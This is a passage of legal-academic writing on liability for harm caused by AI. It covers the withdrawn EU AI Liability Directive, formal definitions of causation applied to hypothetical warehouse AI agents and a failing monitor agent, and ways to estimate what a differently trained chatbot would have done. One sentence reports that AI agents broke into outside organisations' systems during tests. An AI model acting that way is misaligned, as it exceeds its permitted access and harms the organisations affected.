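The delays matter because an injured person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If Paul lived in a country that had missed the deadline, Ines would have to rely on the older national law. The court would interpret that law in line with the directive, but only as far as the law's wording allowed.

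## The withdrawn EU AI Liability Directive: presuming a link from fault to output

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), proposed on 28 September 2022 alongside the new product liability rules, was meant partly for people those rules leave out. The directive would have made it easier to sue anyone, not only a manufacturer, whose fault had led an AI system to do harm. Companies as well as individuals could have used it, for any kind of damage that national law compensates, including discrimination and invasion of privacy. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, before either Parliament or the national governments had agreed on a text. The proposal is still useful for thinking about causation because it split the causal chain in two and made only one part easier to prove.

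The Commission argued that AI systems are so opaque, complex and autonomous that victims may find it excessively difficult to prove that somebody's mistake led to a particular output. It also feared that member states would each write their own rules, since the AI strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal already mentioned plans on liability. It thought reversing the burden of proof might discourage innovation, so it chose rebuttable presumptions as the mildest tool available. It left the definitions of fault, causation and damage to national law.

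### The two links

When a careless act leads to an injury through an AI system, the claimant has to prove a link from the defendant's fault to the system's output, and another from the output to the damage. For example, if a pharmacy's chatbot lacks a dose check and a patient is poisoned, the claimant has to prove that the missing check led the chatbot to display the wrong dose, and that the wrong dose caused the poisoning. The proposal treated a failure to produce an output the same way as an output, so it also covered an alarm that failed to sound.

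Article 4(1) told courts to presume the link from fault to output if three conditions were met:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault had to be the breach of a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
- It was "reasonably likely" that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

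The last condition means that the presumption never covered the link from output to damage. The claimant had to prove that link before the court could presume anything. The Commission went further than Article 4 when it told victims, in questions and answers reproduced in EUbusiness' *AI Liability Directive* (2022), that a court could presume that the breach "caused the damage".

The presumption would have applied only if the breached duty was directly intended to protect against the kind of harm that occurred, so a company that had failed to file paperwork with a regulator would not have faced it in a claim for a broken leg.

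The word "influenced" is easy to satisfy, because a flaw in the training data probably influences almost everything a neural network produces, if only slightly. Yet the court would then presume a full causal link. The defendant could rebut the presumption, and recital 30 gives the example of showing that its fault "could not have caused the damage." If courts had treated that example as the standard, rebuttal would have been very hard, because proving that a flaw could not have made a difference is much harder than proving that it probably didn't.

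### High-risk systems and other systems

The proposal took its categories from the AI Act, the EU's main safety law for AI, which classes some uses as high-risk, including the selection of job applicants. For a high-risk system, the presumption applied unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For any other system, it applied only if the court found that proving the link would be excessively difficult.

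A claimant suing the developer of a high-risk system would have had to prove a breach of particular AI Act requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight or accuracy. A claimant suing a deployer would only have had to prove that it had ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data. People using AI privately would mostly have been exempt from the presumption. Paul, whose household robot learned to speed round corners, would have faced it only if he had materially interfered with how the robot operated, or had failed to set its operating conditions when he was required and able to.

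The disclosure power in Article 3 covered only high-risk systems. A court could order a developer or deployer to hand over relevant evidence, even before a lawsuit began, if the victim had already asked for it and been refused. As under the Product Liability Directive, the victim's claim had to be plausible and the disclosure proportionate. If a defendant disobeyed such an order during a lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. A general-purpose chatbot would probably not have counted as high-risk, so a family like the Raines could not have used Article 3.

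### An applicant rejected by a system that learned from itself

Suppose the directive had become law, and Marta applies for a job at a logistics firm. The firm uses recruitment software that scores each application out of 100 and automatically rejects anyone below 60. Every three months, the software's developer retrains it on its own past decisions, treating the people it rejected as unsuitable. Those people never get the chance to show they could do the job, so a small bias can grow with each retraining.

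In this invented case, the original version took off 4 points for a career break, and each retraining has increased the penalty by half, so after three it is 13.5 points. Marta took two years off after having a child, and she scores 52. She would have scored 61.5 with the original penalty and 65.5 with none.

Marta asks the developer for her score, the training data and any tests for bias. When it refuses, she finds several other rejected mothers with strong CVs, which persuades a court that her claim is plausible, and the court orders disclosure. Once she has sued, the court can also order the developer to preserve evidence, which matters because the next retraining might overwrite the version that rejected her. The documents show that nobody checked the training data for bias. If that breaches the AI Act's rules on data quality, she has proved fault.

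It is reasonably likely that training the software on its own rejections influenced her score, so the court presumes that the breach caused her rejection. Without the presumption, Marta would have to prove how software trained on properly checked data would have scored her, and nobody has trained such software. The presumption shifts that burden to the developer, which could rebut it by training such software and showing that it also scores her below 60, perhaps because it gives more weight to experience she lacks.

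The developer might also try to avoid the presumption by giving Marta everything, including a saved copy of each version, and arguing that she has enough evidence to prove the link herself. The Commission saw this exception as a reason for companies to disclose evidence. But it could leave Marta worse off, because records of the software that existed do not show what better-trained software would have done, and an expert might cost more than she could win. The proposal did not explain whether expertise is "reasonably accessible" to someone who cannot afford it.

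The presumption would have spared her the technical argument, but she would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss. A score above 60 would only have got her an interview. If the firm interviewed five people for one post, and nothing else is known about them, she had a 20% chance of the job. A court that requires her to show that she would more likely than not have got the job would refuse her the lost salary, which is most of her claim. Depending on national law, it might still compensate her for the lost chance or for the discrimination itself.

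The presumption suits Marta's case because the feedback ran entirely inside the software, from its decisions to its training data to its later decisions, and so fell between the fault and the output that hurt her. In K.G.M.'s case the feedback ran through the user, and she would still have had to prove that years of recommendations had made her ill, which was what most of the argument at her trial was about.

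### When a recruiter reads the score

Marta might have lost even the presumption if a recruiter had looked at her score before rejecting her. Recital 15 excluded damage caused by a human assessment where the AI system had only provided information or advice. The Commission reasoned that such damage can be traced to a human decision, so causation is no harder to prove than in a case without AI.

That is unconvincing when a recruiter has 800 applications and opens only the 20 with the highest scores. The recruiter's decision is easy to identify, but Marta would still have to find out why she was not among the 20. *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), by the legal scholar Cristina Frattone, calls the exclusion a serious weakness because people may follow a system's advice without checking it. Frattone thinks courts could have avoided the exclusion by using the Court of Justice's *Schufa*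 ruling on credit scores to hold that a person who relies heavily on an AI system's recommendation has not made the kind of assessment recital 15 meant. Read literally, the recital might also have excluded the chatbot death cases, in which a person read the output and then acted.

### Strict liability and the 2024 study

Mindy Duffourc, a law professor, makes a more basic criticism in Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. The proposal helped only claimants who could show that someone was at fault, and it did not define fault where AI is involved. If an opaque medical system harms a patient although everyone followed the rules, there is no fault that a court could presume to be linked to the system's output.

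In October 2020, a Parliament resolution drafted by the German centre-right member Axel Voss had called for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems and fault-based liability for the operators of other systems. Under strict liability, the claimant has to prove only that the system's operation caused the damage, so they don't need to prove the link between fault and output that the Commission later tried to make easier to establish. Frattone objects that strict liability could be disproportionate for an operator who is an ordinary user with no expertise.

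The Commission put off strict liability because, it said, the kinds of AI products that might justify it were not yet widely available. It proposed to reconsider five years after the directive took effect in national law. Most businesses responding to its consultation thought strict liability disproportionate, while consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported both strict liability and compulsory insurance.

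Parliament's legal affairs committee was not satisfied with the Commission's analysis and asked for another. The new analysis, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), was published that September. It found that the Commission had not explored all the options and had cut short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. Its author, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, had already called the Commission's approach "half-hearted" in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022).

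The study recommended extending the rules to general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, and to other "high-impact" systems. It also discussed mixing fault-based and strict liability. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, the neglected options included strict liability with a cap on damages. The study's boldest recommendation was to replace the directive with a regulation covering all software, which would apply directly in every member state. Marta would then not have to argue that a scoring program is complicated enough to count as AI. A program with fixed rules can be almost as hard for an outsider to examine, although its bias would not have come from learning from itself.

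### The withdrawal

The committee responsible for the proposal never voted on its text. The European Parliament's record of the file, *AI liability directive*, shows that discussions paused until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and that Voss, who was in charge of the file, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025. Parliament and the national governments reached a deal on the Product Liability Directive in December 2023. Some accounts, including Covington & Burling's *The EU Considers Changing the EU AI Liability Directive* (2024), wrongly report that they informally agreed on the text of the AI Liability Directive that month.

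On 11 February 2025, eight days after Voss opened a consultation, the Commission announced it intended to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". In May, Parliament's internal market committee voted 32 to 15 for an opinion rejecting the text, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability "premature" and "superfluous"*. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July and published it on 6 October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025).

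Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in the Court of Justice, but its legal affairs committee voted 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against doing so (European Parliament, *Minutes*, 2025). *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that progressive members held back to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit, so the vote was not quite an endorsement of the withdrawal.

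Opponents of the directive argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules were enough, and that another law would add complexity. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran describes a coalition of governments, led by France, that doubted the directive was needed. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented national rules. Her argument has some merit, because member states could have kept rules more favourable to claimants. But without the directive they have no common rules on fault, so her argument supports Hacker's regulation better than it supports doing nothing.

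Supporters of the directive blamed its withdrawal on lobbying by the technology industry. Voss warned of a "Wild West", according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. Frattone thinks the withdrawal hurts victims more than businesses, because companies would have needed advice on each country's law in any case.

The argument resumed in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in a debate in Parliament on 22 October, the Maltese socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would also cover the development and testing of AI. Such an act could apply to incidents like the false police tip. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied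 that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules.

Kokalari's reply does not address compensation. The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, and the socialist member Brando Benifei points out in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) that a fine does not compensate the victim. The Commission had made the same point in 2022. Its representative in the debate, Jozef Síkela, defended the withdrawal on more practical grounds, saying that the national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight. When the Commission dropped the directive, it promised to consider another proposal or a different approach, but neither report of the debate mentions one.

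### Who has to rely on national fault law

People whose losses fall outside the Product Liability Directive must now usually prove both links under national law. They include companies, people who have lost only money, and victims of discrimination or invasion of privacy. People suing a careless deployer rather than a manufacturer must also usually prove both links, even if they were physically injured. Some claimants have other routes, such as a contract or data protection law. Marta could sue the logistics firm under equal-treatment law, which would require the firm to disprove discrimination once she had shown facts suggesting it. She could probably sue the developer that retrained the software only under national fault law.

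Duffourc is fairly optimistic about this, because national courts have long experience of adapting fault-based liability to new technology. They may well develop their own presumptions, but a claimant cannot know in advance whether a court will do so in her case. The directive would not have helped anyone yet, even if it had not been withdrawn. Voss hoped for a final vote in Parliament in February 2026, and member states would then have had two years to change their laws, so the presumption would have covered only harm from about 2028 onward.

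## Formal definitions of a cause, applied to two AI agents

The EU's presumptions help claimants who cannot find out what happened. But lawyers who agree about every event can still disagree about what caused a harm, because the but-for test and the NESS test sometimes give different results. Computer scientists and philosophers have tried to write definitions exact enough to settle such cases. Most of these definitions use structural causal models, which describe a situation with variables and equations for how each variable depends on the others.

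Suppose that two companies each run an AI agent in the same warehouse. Either agent, A or B, can order a water valve opened, and either order floods a storeroom. One night both agents give the order, and the water ruins a tenant's stock. Let A be 1 if agent A gives the order and 0 if it doesn't, define B in the same way, and let F be 1 if the storeroom floods. The equation for the flood is:

F = max(A, B)

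F takes the larger of the two values, so it is 1 if at least one agent gives the order. The equation runs only from orders to flooding, so if a burst pipe floods the room, nobody should conclude that an agent gave an order. To find out what would have happened without A's order, an expert sets A to 0, leaves everything else unchanged and recalculates F. The model treats facts such as the water pressure and the agents' instructions as fixed, so it cannot be used to identify them as causes.

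The variables stand for orders, but a court asks about breaches. Whether a better-trained agent would have given the order is usually a matter of probability. For simplicity, we assume that both companies were careless and that neither agent would have given the order if its company had taken care.

### Both orders take effect

If A had not given its order, F would still be 1, because max(0, 1) = 1. The result is the same if only B's order is removed, so neither order is a cause under the but-for test. Both are causes under the NESS test, as both fires are when two fires merge.

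Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a third answer. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published their original definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005 after a counterexample. The modified version lets an expert change the suspected cause while freezing any other facts as they actually were. In a model M with background facts u, the event X = x is a cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions. (X can be one variable or several.)

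- **AC1:** The event and the outcome both happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2:** For some other value x′ of X, and some set W of variables frozen at their actual values w, the outcome would not have happened. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3:** X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets the other two conditions.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, the arrow means "set to", and ¬ means "not".

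A's order fails AC2 by itself, because the room still floods when the expert sets that order to 0, whether or not the expert freezes B's order. B's order fails for the same reason. But if the expert sets both orders to 0, the room stays dry, so the pair of orders is the cause and each order is part of it. If the valve had needed both orders, each would have been a but-for cause, and therefore a cause by itself under the definition.

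Wright and Puppe object to definitions that treat a combination of conditions as a cause. They think it illogical to call the combination a cause while denying that its members are causes, and they warn that it could include irrelevant conditions. AC3 excludes irrelevant conditions, so "the storeroom light was on" could not be added to the two orders. On the first objection, Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of a cause under the modified definition. A court using that definition would therefore have to accept "part of a cause" as enough for liability, or it would repeat the mistake of the but-for test.

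Hana Chockler and Halpern had already proposed a way to grade causes in *Responsibility and blame* (2004). Their degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. The expert has to make one change, canceling B's order, before the flood depends on A's order, so A's degree is 1/2. B's degree is also 1/2, for the same reason. In Halpern's election example, each of the six winning voters in a 6–5 vote has a degree of 1, while each of the eleven voters in an 11–0 vote has a degree of 1/6.

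These degrees are not probabilities and need not add up to 1. They are also a poor guide to damages. If the agents of ten careless companies had each given a sufficient order, each company's degree would be 1/10, although none had behaved better than A's company. Halpern calls the definition naive and mentions an alternative, 1/2^k, which would reduce each company's degree to 1/512.

Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also depends on what a person knew or should have known. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations that the person should have thought possible, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose A's company should have expected a 20% chance that B would give the order too. The degree of responsibility of A's order is 1 if it is the only one and 1/2 if B also gives the order. The company's degree of blame is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.9. This measure is closer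 to what a negligence lawyer cares about, but it requires agreement on the 20%.

### The first order locks out the second

Now suppose that A's order arrives a second before B's. The valve's controller carries out A's order and locks the controls, so it rejects B's. A model of this needs two more variables. Let RA be 1 if the controller carries out A's order, and RB be 1 if it carries out B's.

- RA = A
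- RB = min(B, 1 − RA)
- F = max(RA, RB)

Both agents gave the order, so A, B and RA are 1, RB is 0, and the room floods. The but-for test still finds no cause, because without A's order the controller would have obeyed B. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition does better because it lets the expert hold RB at its actual value of 0. If the expert then cancels A's order, nothing opens the valve and the room stays dry, so A's order is a cause by itself. Cancelling B's order changes nothing, whatever the expert holds fixed, so B's order is not part of any cause.

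The three-variable model could not have shown this. Halpern concludes that a model can identify the real cause in a case of preemption only if it includes a variable whose value would have been different if the rival had been the cause. Lawyers already look for such evidence, for example by asking which side a bullet entered from. In the valve case, the evidence is the controller's record of rejecting B's order. If nobody kept that record, the expert may have to use the simpler model, in which A and B each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. With the record, A's degree is 1 and B's is 0.

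If lawyers apply NESS informally, they can mistake B's rejected order for a cause. The room floods whenever B gives the order, because either the controller obeys B or A has already opened the valve. A set of conditions that includes B's order therefore seems sufficient for a flood, and the set is no longer sufficient once the order is removed.

Halpern makes this objection with one of Wright's own examples. Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison can work. Wright answers that the poison would be a cause only if Pamela had been alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that the poisoned tea guarantees her death with or without that condition, since if she isn't alive by then, she is already dead. If the list of conditions must include her being alive, perhaps it must also include that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.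 NESS does not define "sufficient", so it gives no way to determine when the list is complete.

Wright replies by distinguishing two kinds of sufficiency. Facts are lawfully sufficient for a harm if, given those facts, the laws of nature guarantee it. They are causally sufficient only if every condition in the "if" part of a causal law was met. Wright and Puppe describe someone who drinks a lethal poison and is then beheaded with an axe. The poison had guaranteed her death, but the process by which it kills was never completed. Similarly, an order opens the valve if the controls are unlocked when it arrives, but they were locked when B's order arrived, so that condition was not met.

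Fumerton and Kress suspect this is circular, because it explains causation using a kind of sufficiency that is itself causal. The objection is fair as philosophy, but it matters less for the valve, because an engineer wrote down the controller's rules and a court can read them. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for how a teenager responds to a chatbot.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) makes Wright's reply precise by treating the structural equations as the causal laws. A set of facts is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's own equation produces it from those facts, whatever values the other variables take. The equation for F contains only RA and RB, so B's order is not sufficient for F = 1, even though a flood always follows it. RA = 1 is sufficient, so it is a direct cause of the flood. An event also counts as a cause if a chain of direct causes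 links it to the outcome. Such a chain runs from A's order through RA = 1 to the flood, but none runs from B's order.

This version of NESS handles the lockout correctly but has a different fault. Suppose A had stayed silent and B's order had flooded the room. The controller obeyed B partly because the controls were unlocked, and they were unlocked because A was silent. That is a chain of direct causes, so A's silence counts as a cause of the flood, even though A's order would also have flooded the room.

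Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition fixes this by requiring a cause to make a difference to how the outcome came about. A chain of direct causes must link the event to the outcome along some path of variables, and there must be an alternative to the event that would not have caused the same outcome along that path or any part of it. A's silence leads to the outcome through RA and then RB. A's order would have led to it through RA alone, which is part of that path, so the silence isn't a cause. When A does give the order, the path is RA alone. Silence would have needed RB, which is not on that path, so the order is a cause. Courts would seldom need this fix, because a company is rarely careless just because its agent stayed silent.

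Scholars have not agreed on a formal version of NESS. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, offered an earlier one, which Beckers rejects because it can fail to identify even a but-for cause. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, then defended a more elaborate definition than counterfactual NESS. Wright told Beckers that he is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation". People can accept NESS without agreeing on a formal version, and Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept it and that courts increasingly do when they learn of it.

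Chance is a further problem, because an agent built on a language model may give an order on one run and not on the next. Fumerton and Kress imagine a neighbour who plants a bomb that goes off when a radioactive atom happens to decay. Planting the bomb was not part of any set of facts sufficient for the explosion, so NESS does not count it as a cause. The but-for test does count it. If another neighbour has also planted an ordinary bomb that would have gone off ten minutes later, neither test counts the first planting as a cause.

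Halpern's models handle randomness by including everything unpredictable in the background facts. Given the actual random draw, the agent's settings determine its order. For an atom, this determinism is only a convenient assumption, but in software the draw is usually a number that the company could have saved.

### A monitor that did nothing

This example adds a third company to the version in which both orders take effect. The company's monitoring agent should stop dangerous orders. The variable S is 1 if the agent stops them and 0 if it doesn't.

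F = min(max(A, B), 1 − S)

Both agents ordered the valve opened and the monitor did not intervene (S = 0), so the room flooded. If S had been 1, the room would have stayed dry, so the monitor's failure is a but-for cause. Neither order is a but-for cause, because if one had been cancelled, the other would still have opened the valve. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the monitor's failure is a cause by itself, and the two orders together are another cause. The NESS test counts all three as causes. A court that used only the but-for test would hold liable the company whose monitor failed, but not the two companies whose agents opened the valve.

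The degrees of responsibility look just as odd, at 1 for the monitor and 1/2 for each order. The monitor's degree is 1 because it could have prevented the flood by itself. The degrees don't measure how badly anyone behaved, so a jury dividing fault, as in *Benavides*, could sensibly give the monitor's company the smallest share.

The equations represent doing nothing in the same way as any other event. Some philosophers object that an absence cannot cause anything, but Wright and Puppe argue that omissions are an essential part of every causal process that involves human action. The practical difficulty is that there are too many omissions. Fumerton and Kress consider a railway switchman who fails to prevent a collision. The collision would not have happened if he had acted, but it also would not have happened if Bill Gates had been watching him carefully, so Gates's failure to watch him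 passes the same test.

An expert can leave Bill Gates out of the model. Halpern describes another solution, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are and lets AC2 use an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A monitor's failure to stop an order then counts as a cause, because it is normal for a monitor to stop orders that it was installed to stop. A passing electrician's failure to cancel the order doesn't count, since electricians don't normally cancel orders in someone else's warehouse.

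Halpern's second reason for adding normality is that people can judge two cases differently even when both have the same equations. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison a cup of coffee, a bodyguard puts an antidote into it, and the person who drinks it survives. The assassin's restraint and the antidote were each enough for survival, just as each agent's order was enough for the flood. The equations therefore match, and a definition that uses only the equations must give the same answer in both cases. Yet most people would say that the antidote did nothing, while both orders plainly matter.

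For omissions, though, courts probably don't need the ranking. Fumerton and Kress point out that the law considers only wrongful conduct, and Bill Gates had no duty to watch the switchman. Ranking situations by what people ought to do also makes factual cause depend partly on duty, and American courts have worked to keep the two separate.

### Each side's own model

The definitions identify causes only within a model, which someone has to choose. Suppose B's company hires an expert to analyse the night when both orders took effect. The expert adds a variable O, which is 1 if B's order was the only one.

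- O = min(B, 1 − A)
- F = max(A, O)

This model predicts a flood in the same circumstances as the original. But O was actually 0, because A gave an order too, so the expert may hold O at 0 while cancelling A's order. The room then stays dry. A's order is now a cause by itself, and B's order is not even part of one. A's company can hire an expert who does the same with A and B swapped.

Halpern gives an equivalent example, in which lightning and a dropped match burn down a forest, and sees it as an advantage of the definition. In his view, the extra variable shows that the modeller cares whether the fire was due to the lightning. That is reasonable in science, but in a lawsuit each company cares only that the flood was due to the other.

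A judge can reject both models by asking what the extra variable stands for. RB stood for something that the controller does, and an engineer could block B's order at that point and see what happened. O only describes the two orders. To freeze O at 0 after cancelling A's order, the expert must suppose that B gave the only order and also that it didn't, which no engineer could set up as a test.

Other modelling choices are harder to regulate. Suppose that A's order lets in 100 litres and B's lets in 60, and that 80 litres are enough to ruin the stock. Under the modified definition, only A's order is a cause. Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, B's order is also a cause if A could have let in some amount in between, such as 50 litres, but not if A could only let in 100 litres or none. For such cases, Halpern suggests following the options that the defendant actually had. B's liability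 would then depend on whether A controlled a dial or an on-off switch, which seems strange.

NESS has the same problem. Wright and Puppe, who defend it together, disagree about cases like this one. Wright would describe A's contribution as "at least 20 litres", which makes B's 60 litres necessary to reach 80. Puppe would not allow that description, because A's order was enough by itself.

Rankings of normality are the easiest part to abuse. Halpern admits that a modeller can prevent any event from counting as a cause by ranking what actually happened as more normal than every alternative the test relies on. The monitor's maker might show that its product misses nine dangerous orders in ten, and argue that missing these two was normal. If the court accepted that ranking, the failure would no longer count as a cause, and the maker would escape liability because its product failed so often.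 The court should instead rank situations by the standard the monitor had to meet. In Halpern's example, a seat belt may count as the cause of a death if it fell short of the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and broke under extreme force.

Systems that learn from their users add another choice. Halpern's definitions require models without loops, so K.G.M.'s viewing and her feed could not each depend on the other. An expert would have to split them by time, so that Monday's viewing affects Tuesday's feed and Tuesday's feed affects Tuesday's viewing. Ten years of daily steps would need more than 7,000 variables. Even with 30 yes-or-no variables, an expert would have over a billion sets of facts to freeze. Halpern also proves that checking for a single cause is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

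Lawyers already make similar choices when they describe an event. In the two English burn cases, the result depended on whether the court described the accident as a burn or as an eruption. A lawyer can also satisfy the but-for test by calling the harm "a flood caused by two orders", which would not have happened without both. Wright and Puppe object that this assumes the answer, and that including a victim's hat in the description of an injury could likewise make the hat a cause.

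A model is easier to challenge than a description like that. The expert has to write down each variable and equation, and the other side can change one and see whether the result changes. Halpern argues that this rightly shifts the disagreement to which model represents the events better. But jurors may mistake "one half" for a measurement and never hear about the variable that produced it. A claimant who cannot afford an expert may be unable to find that variable. A judge could reduce the risk of misleading jurors by requiring each expert to run the other's model and explain any variable that changes the answer.

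## Estimating what a differently trained system would have done

The warehouse example assumed that neither agent would have ordered the valve opened if its company had taken care. When the alleged breach is in how a developer trained or tested its system, the main dispute is usually over what the system would have done if the developer had taken care. An expert can give the court only a probability, and often only a range of probabilities.

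### From the training choice to the harm

In an invented case, Nadia describes chest pain to a health chatbot, which tells her that it can wait until Monday. She waits, and a heart attack on Sunday leaves her disabled. She argues that the developer should have removed unreliable medical advice from the training data. A structural causal model of her claim has three equations:

- policy = f(training choice, luck in training)
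- reply = g(policy, conversation, luck in sampling)
- harm = h(reply, circumstances)

The luck in training comes from the weights' random starting values and the random order of the training data. The luck in sampling comes from the draws that pick each fragment of the reply. Nadia's circumstances include everything else, such as whether a relative might have driven her to hospital anyway.

If an expert knew all of this, the but-for question would have a definite answer. The expert would change the training choice, leave the luck and the circumstances as they were, and work out whether Nadia still came to harm. Since nobody knows all of it, the question becomes how likely it is that careful training would have spared her, given that the training was careless and she did come to harm. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity:

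PN = P(no harm with careful training | careless training and harm)

To win, Nadia needs a PN above one half. This is hard to show because she went through that weekend only once, with one version of the chatbot. A trial on many patients can show how often each version leads to harm, but not whether both versions would harm the same people.

### What the harm rates can prove

Let p1 be the rate of harm with the breach and p0 the rate without it. Suppose also that the training choice is independent of the other causes of harm, as it would be if the developer had assigned patients to the two versions by lottery. Tian and Pearl prove that

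max(0, (p1 − p0)/p1) ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p0)/p1)

and that the two rates alone cannot give a narrower range.

Suppose that of every 100 patients with Nadia's symptoms, 40 are harmed with the careless version and 10 with the careful one. The worst possibility for Nadia is that those 10 are all among the 40. Careful training would still have spared the other 30, so PN is at least 30/40, or 75%, and she wins.

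Now suppose the careless version harms 40 of every 100 people and the careful version harms 30. If the 30 are all among the 40, careful training would have spared only 10 of the 40, and the probability of necessity (PN) is 25%. If the careful version instead harms 30 of the 60 people whom the careless version leaves unhurt, careful training would have spared all 40, and PN is 100%. A range of 25% to 100% is too wide to settle whether careless training caused a particular person's harm.

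The upper limit rarely helps a developer, because it falls below 100% only if the two rates add up to more than 100%, and most harms are far too rare for that. A developer can therefore almost never use harm rates to prove that carelessness probably didn't cause an injury, though an injured person can use them to prove that it probably did.

PN equals its lower limit under an assumption called monotonicity, which here means that careful training never harms a patient whom careless training would have spared. Under this assumption, the 30 patients harmed with careful training are all among the 40 harmed with careless training, so PN is exactly 25% and Nadia loses. The earlier example of an agent that made 3 errors per 1,000 tasks instead of 2 relied on the same assumption.

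Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for some precautions. For example, a filter that blocks doses above the maximum will not cause an overdose. The assumption is much less reasonable for retraining, which can change answers that nobody meant to change. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome, then regenerated sentences on unrelated subjects with the same random draws. Those sentences changed by 10–15% on a measure of how much two texts differ. They also compared a Llama 3 model with a version trained further to follow instructions. The original had falsely described an academic as a director of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the retrained version falsely described him as a politician.

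If retraining moves errors around in this way, PN is above the lower limit. If chance alone decided which patients the careful version harmed, that version would harm 30% of the 40, or 12, and PN would be 70%. Nadia could look for evidence that errors move by running both versions on the same saved conversations and checking whether they fail on the same ones.

She can also narrow the range by looking at patients more like herself. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derives tighter bounds this way. Suppose half the patients are women, and the careless version harms 70% of the women and 10% of the men, while the careful version harms 20% of the women and 40% of the men. The overall rates are still 40% and 30%. But for a woman PN is at least 50/70, or 71%, so Nadia wins, even though careful training would have been worse for men. *Bounding Probabilities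 of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) tightens the bounds by using incomplete knowledge of which variables affect which.

### Doubling the risk

The doubling-of-risk rule from toxic-exposure cases is equivalent to requiring that the lower limit on PN exceed one half, since (p1 − p0)/p1 exceeds one half when p1 is more than twice p0. Tian and Pearl call the rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not", because PN can be well above its lower limit.

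A ratio below 2 therefore doesn't show that the exposure probably did no harm. *Epidemiological evidence in law* makes this point about a South Korean Supreme Court decision on smoking and lung cancer. Nadia would still lose if the 40% and 30% rates were her only evidence, because she has the burden of proof. But a judge who dismissed her case because she hadn't shown a doubling, regardless of her other evidence, would be assuming monotonicity.

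Some compensation schemes use similar calculations outside court. According to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces*, national insurance schemes in some countries accept a cancer as work-related if the exposure doubles the risk. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2018) report in *Probability of causation for occupational cancer after exposure to ionizing radiation* that Korea has calculated a probability of causation in compensation cases since 2005.

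The ratio can miss harm when exposure only makes it happen sooner. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives a hypothetical example of two exposed people, each with an unexposed twin. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies first and the unexposed twin dies later, before the study ends. Both twins in the second pair survive. Each group has one death, so the exposure seems to have had no effect, although it made one person die sooner. An expert can avoid this mistake by counting deaths only up to the date of the victim's death. This could matter a great deal in the chatbot death cases.

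The bounds can also mislead if patients choose their own version of the chatbot. If the sickest patients prefer one version, its harm rate will partly reflect how sick they were. Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit over a drug to show how much this can matter. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who took the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who didn't. These rates put the lower limit at 12.5%. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of every 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who didn't.

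Suppose 1,000 patients chose the drug and 1,000 refused it. According to the trial, 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 people who refused it and died account for all of those deaths, so the two who took it and died would have lived without it, and PN is 100%. Tian and Pearl made up these numbers, and in a real study a difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance. An AI company may have both results from randomised tests of new versions and records of ordinary use, and a plaintiff should ask for both.

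### Can group statistics prove one person's case?

A developer could accept this arithmetic but object that it concerns other people, and that careful training either would have spared Nadia or wouldn't have. If 100 patients in her position sue and PN is 75%, all 100 win, including the 25 whom careful training would not have helped. If PN is 40%, all 100 lose, although careful training would have spared 40 of them.

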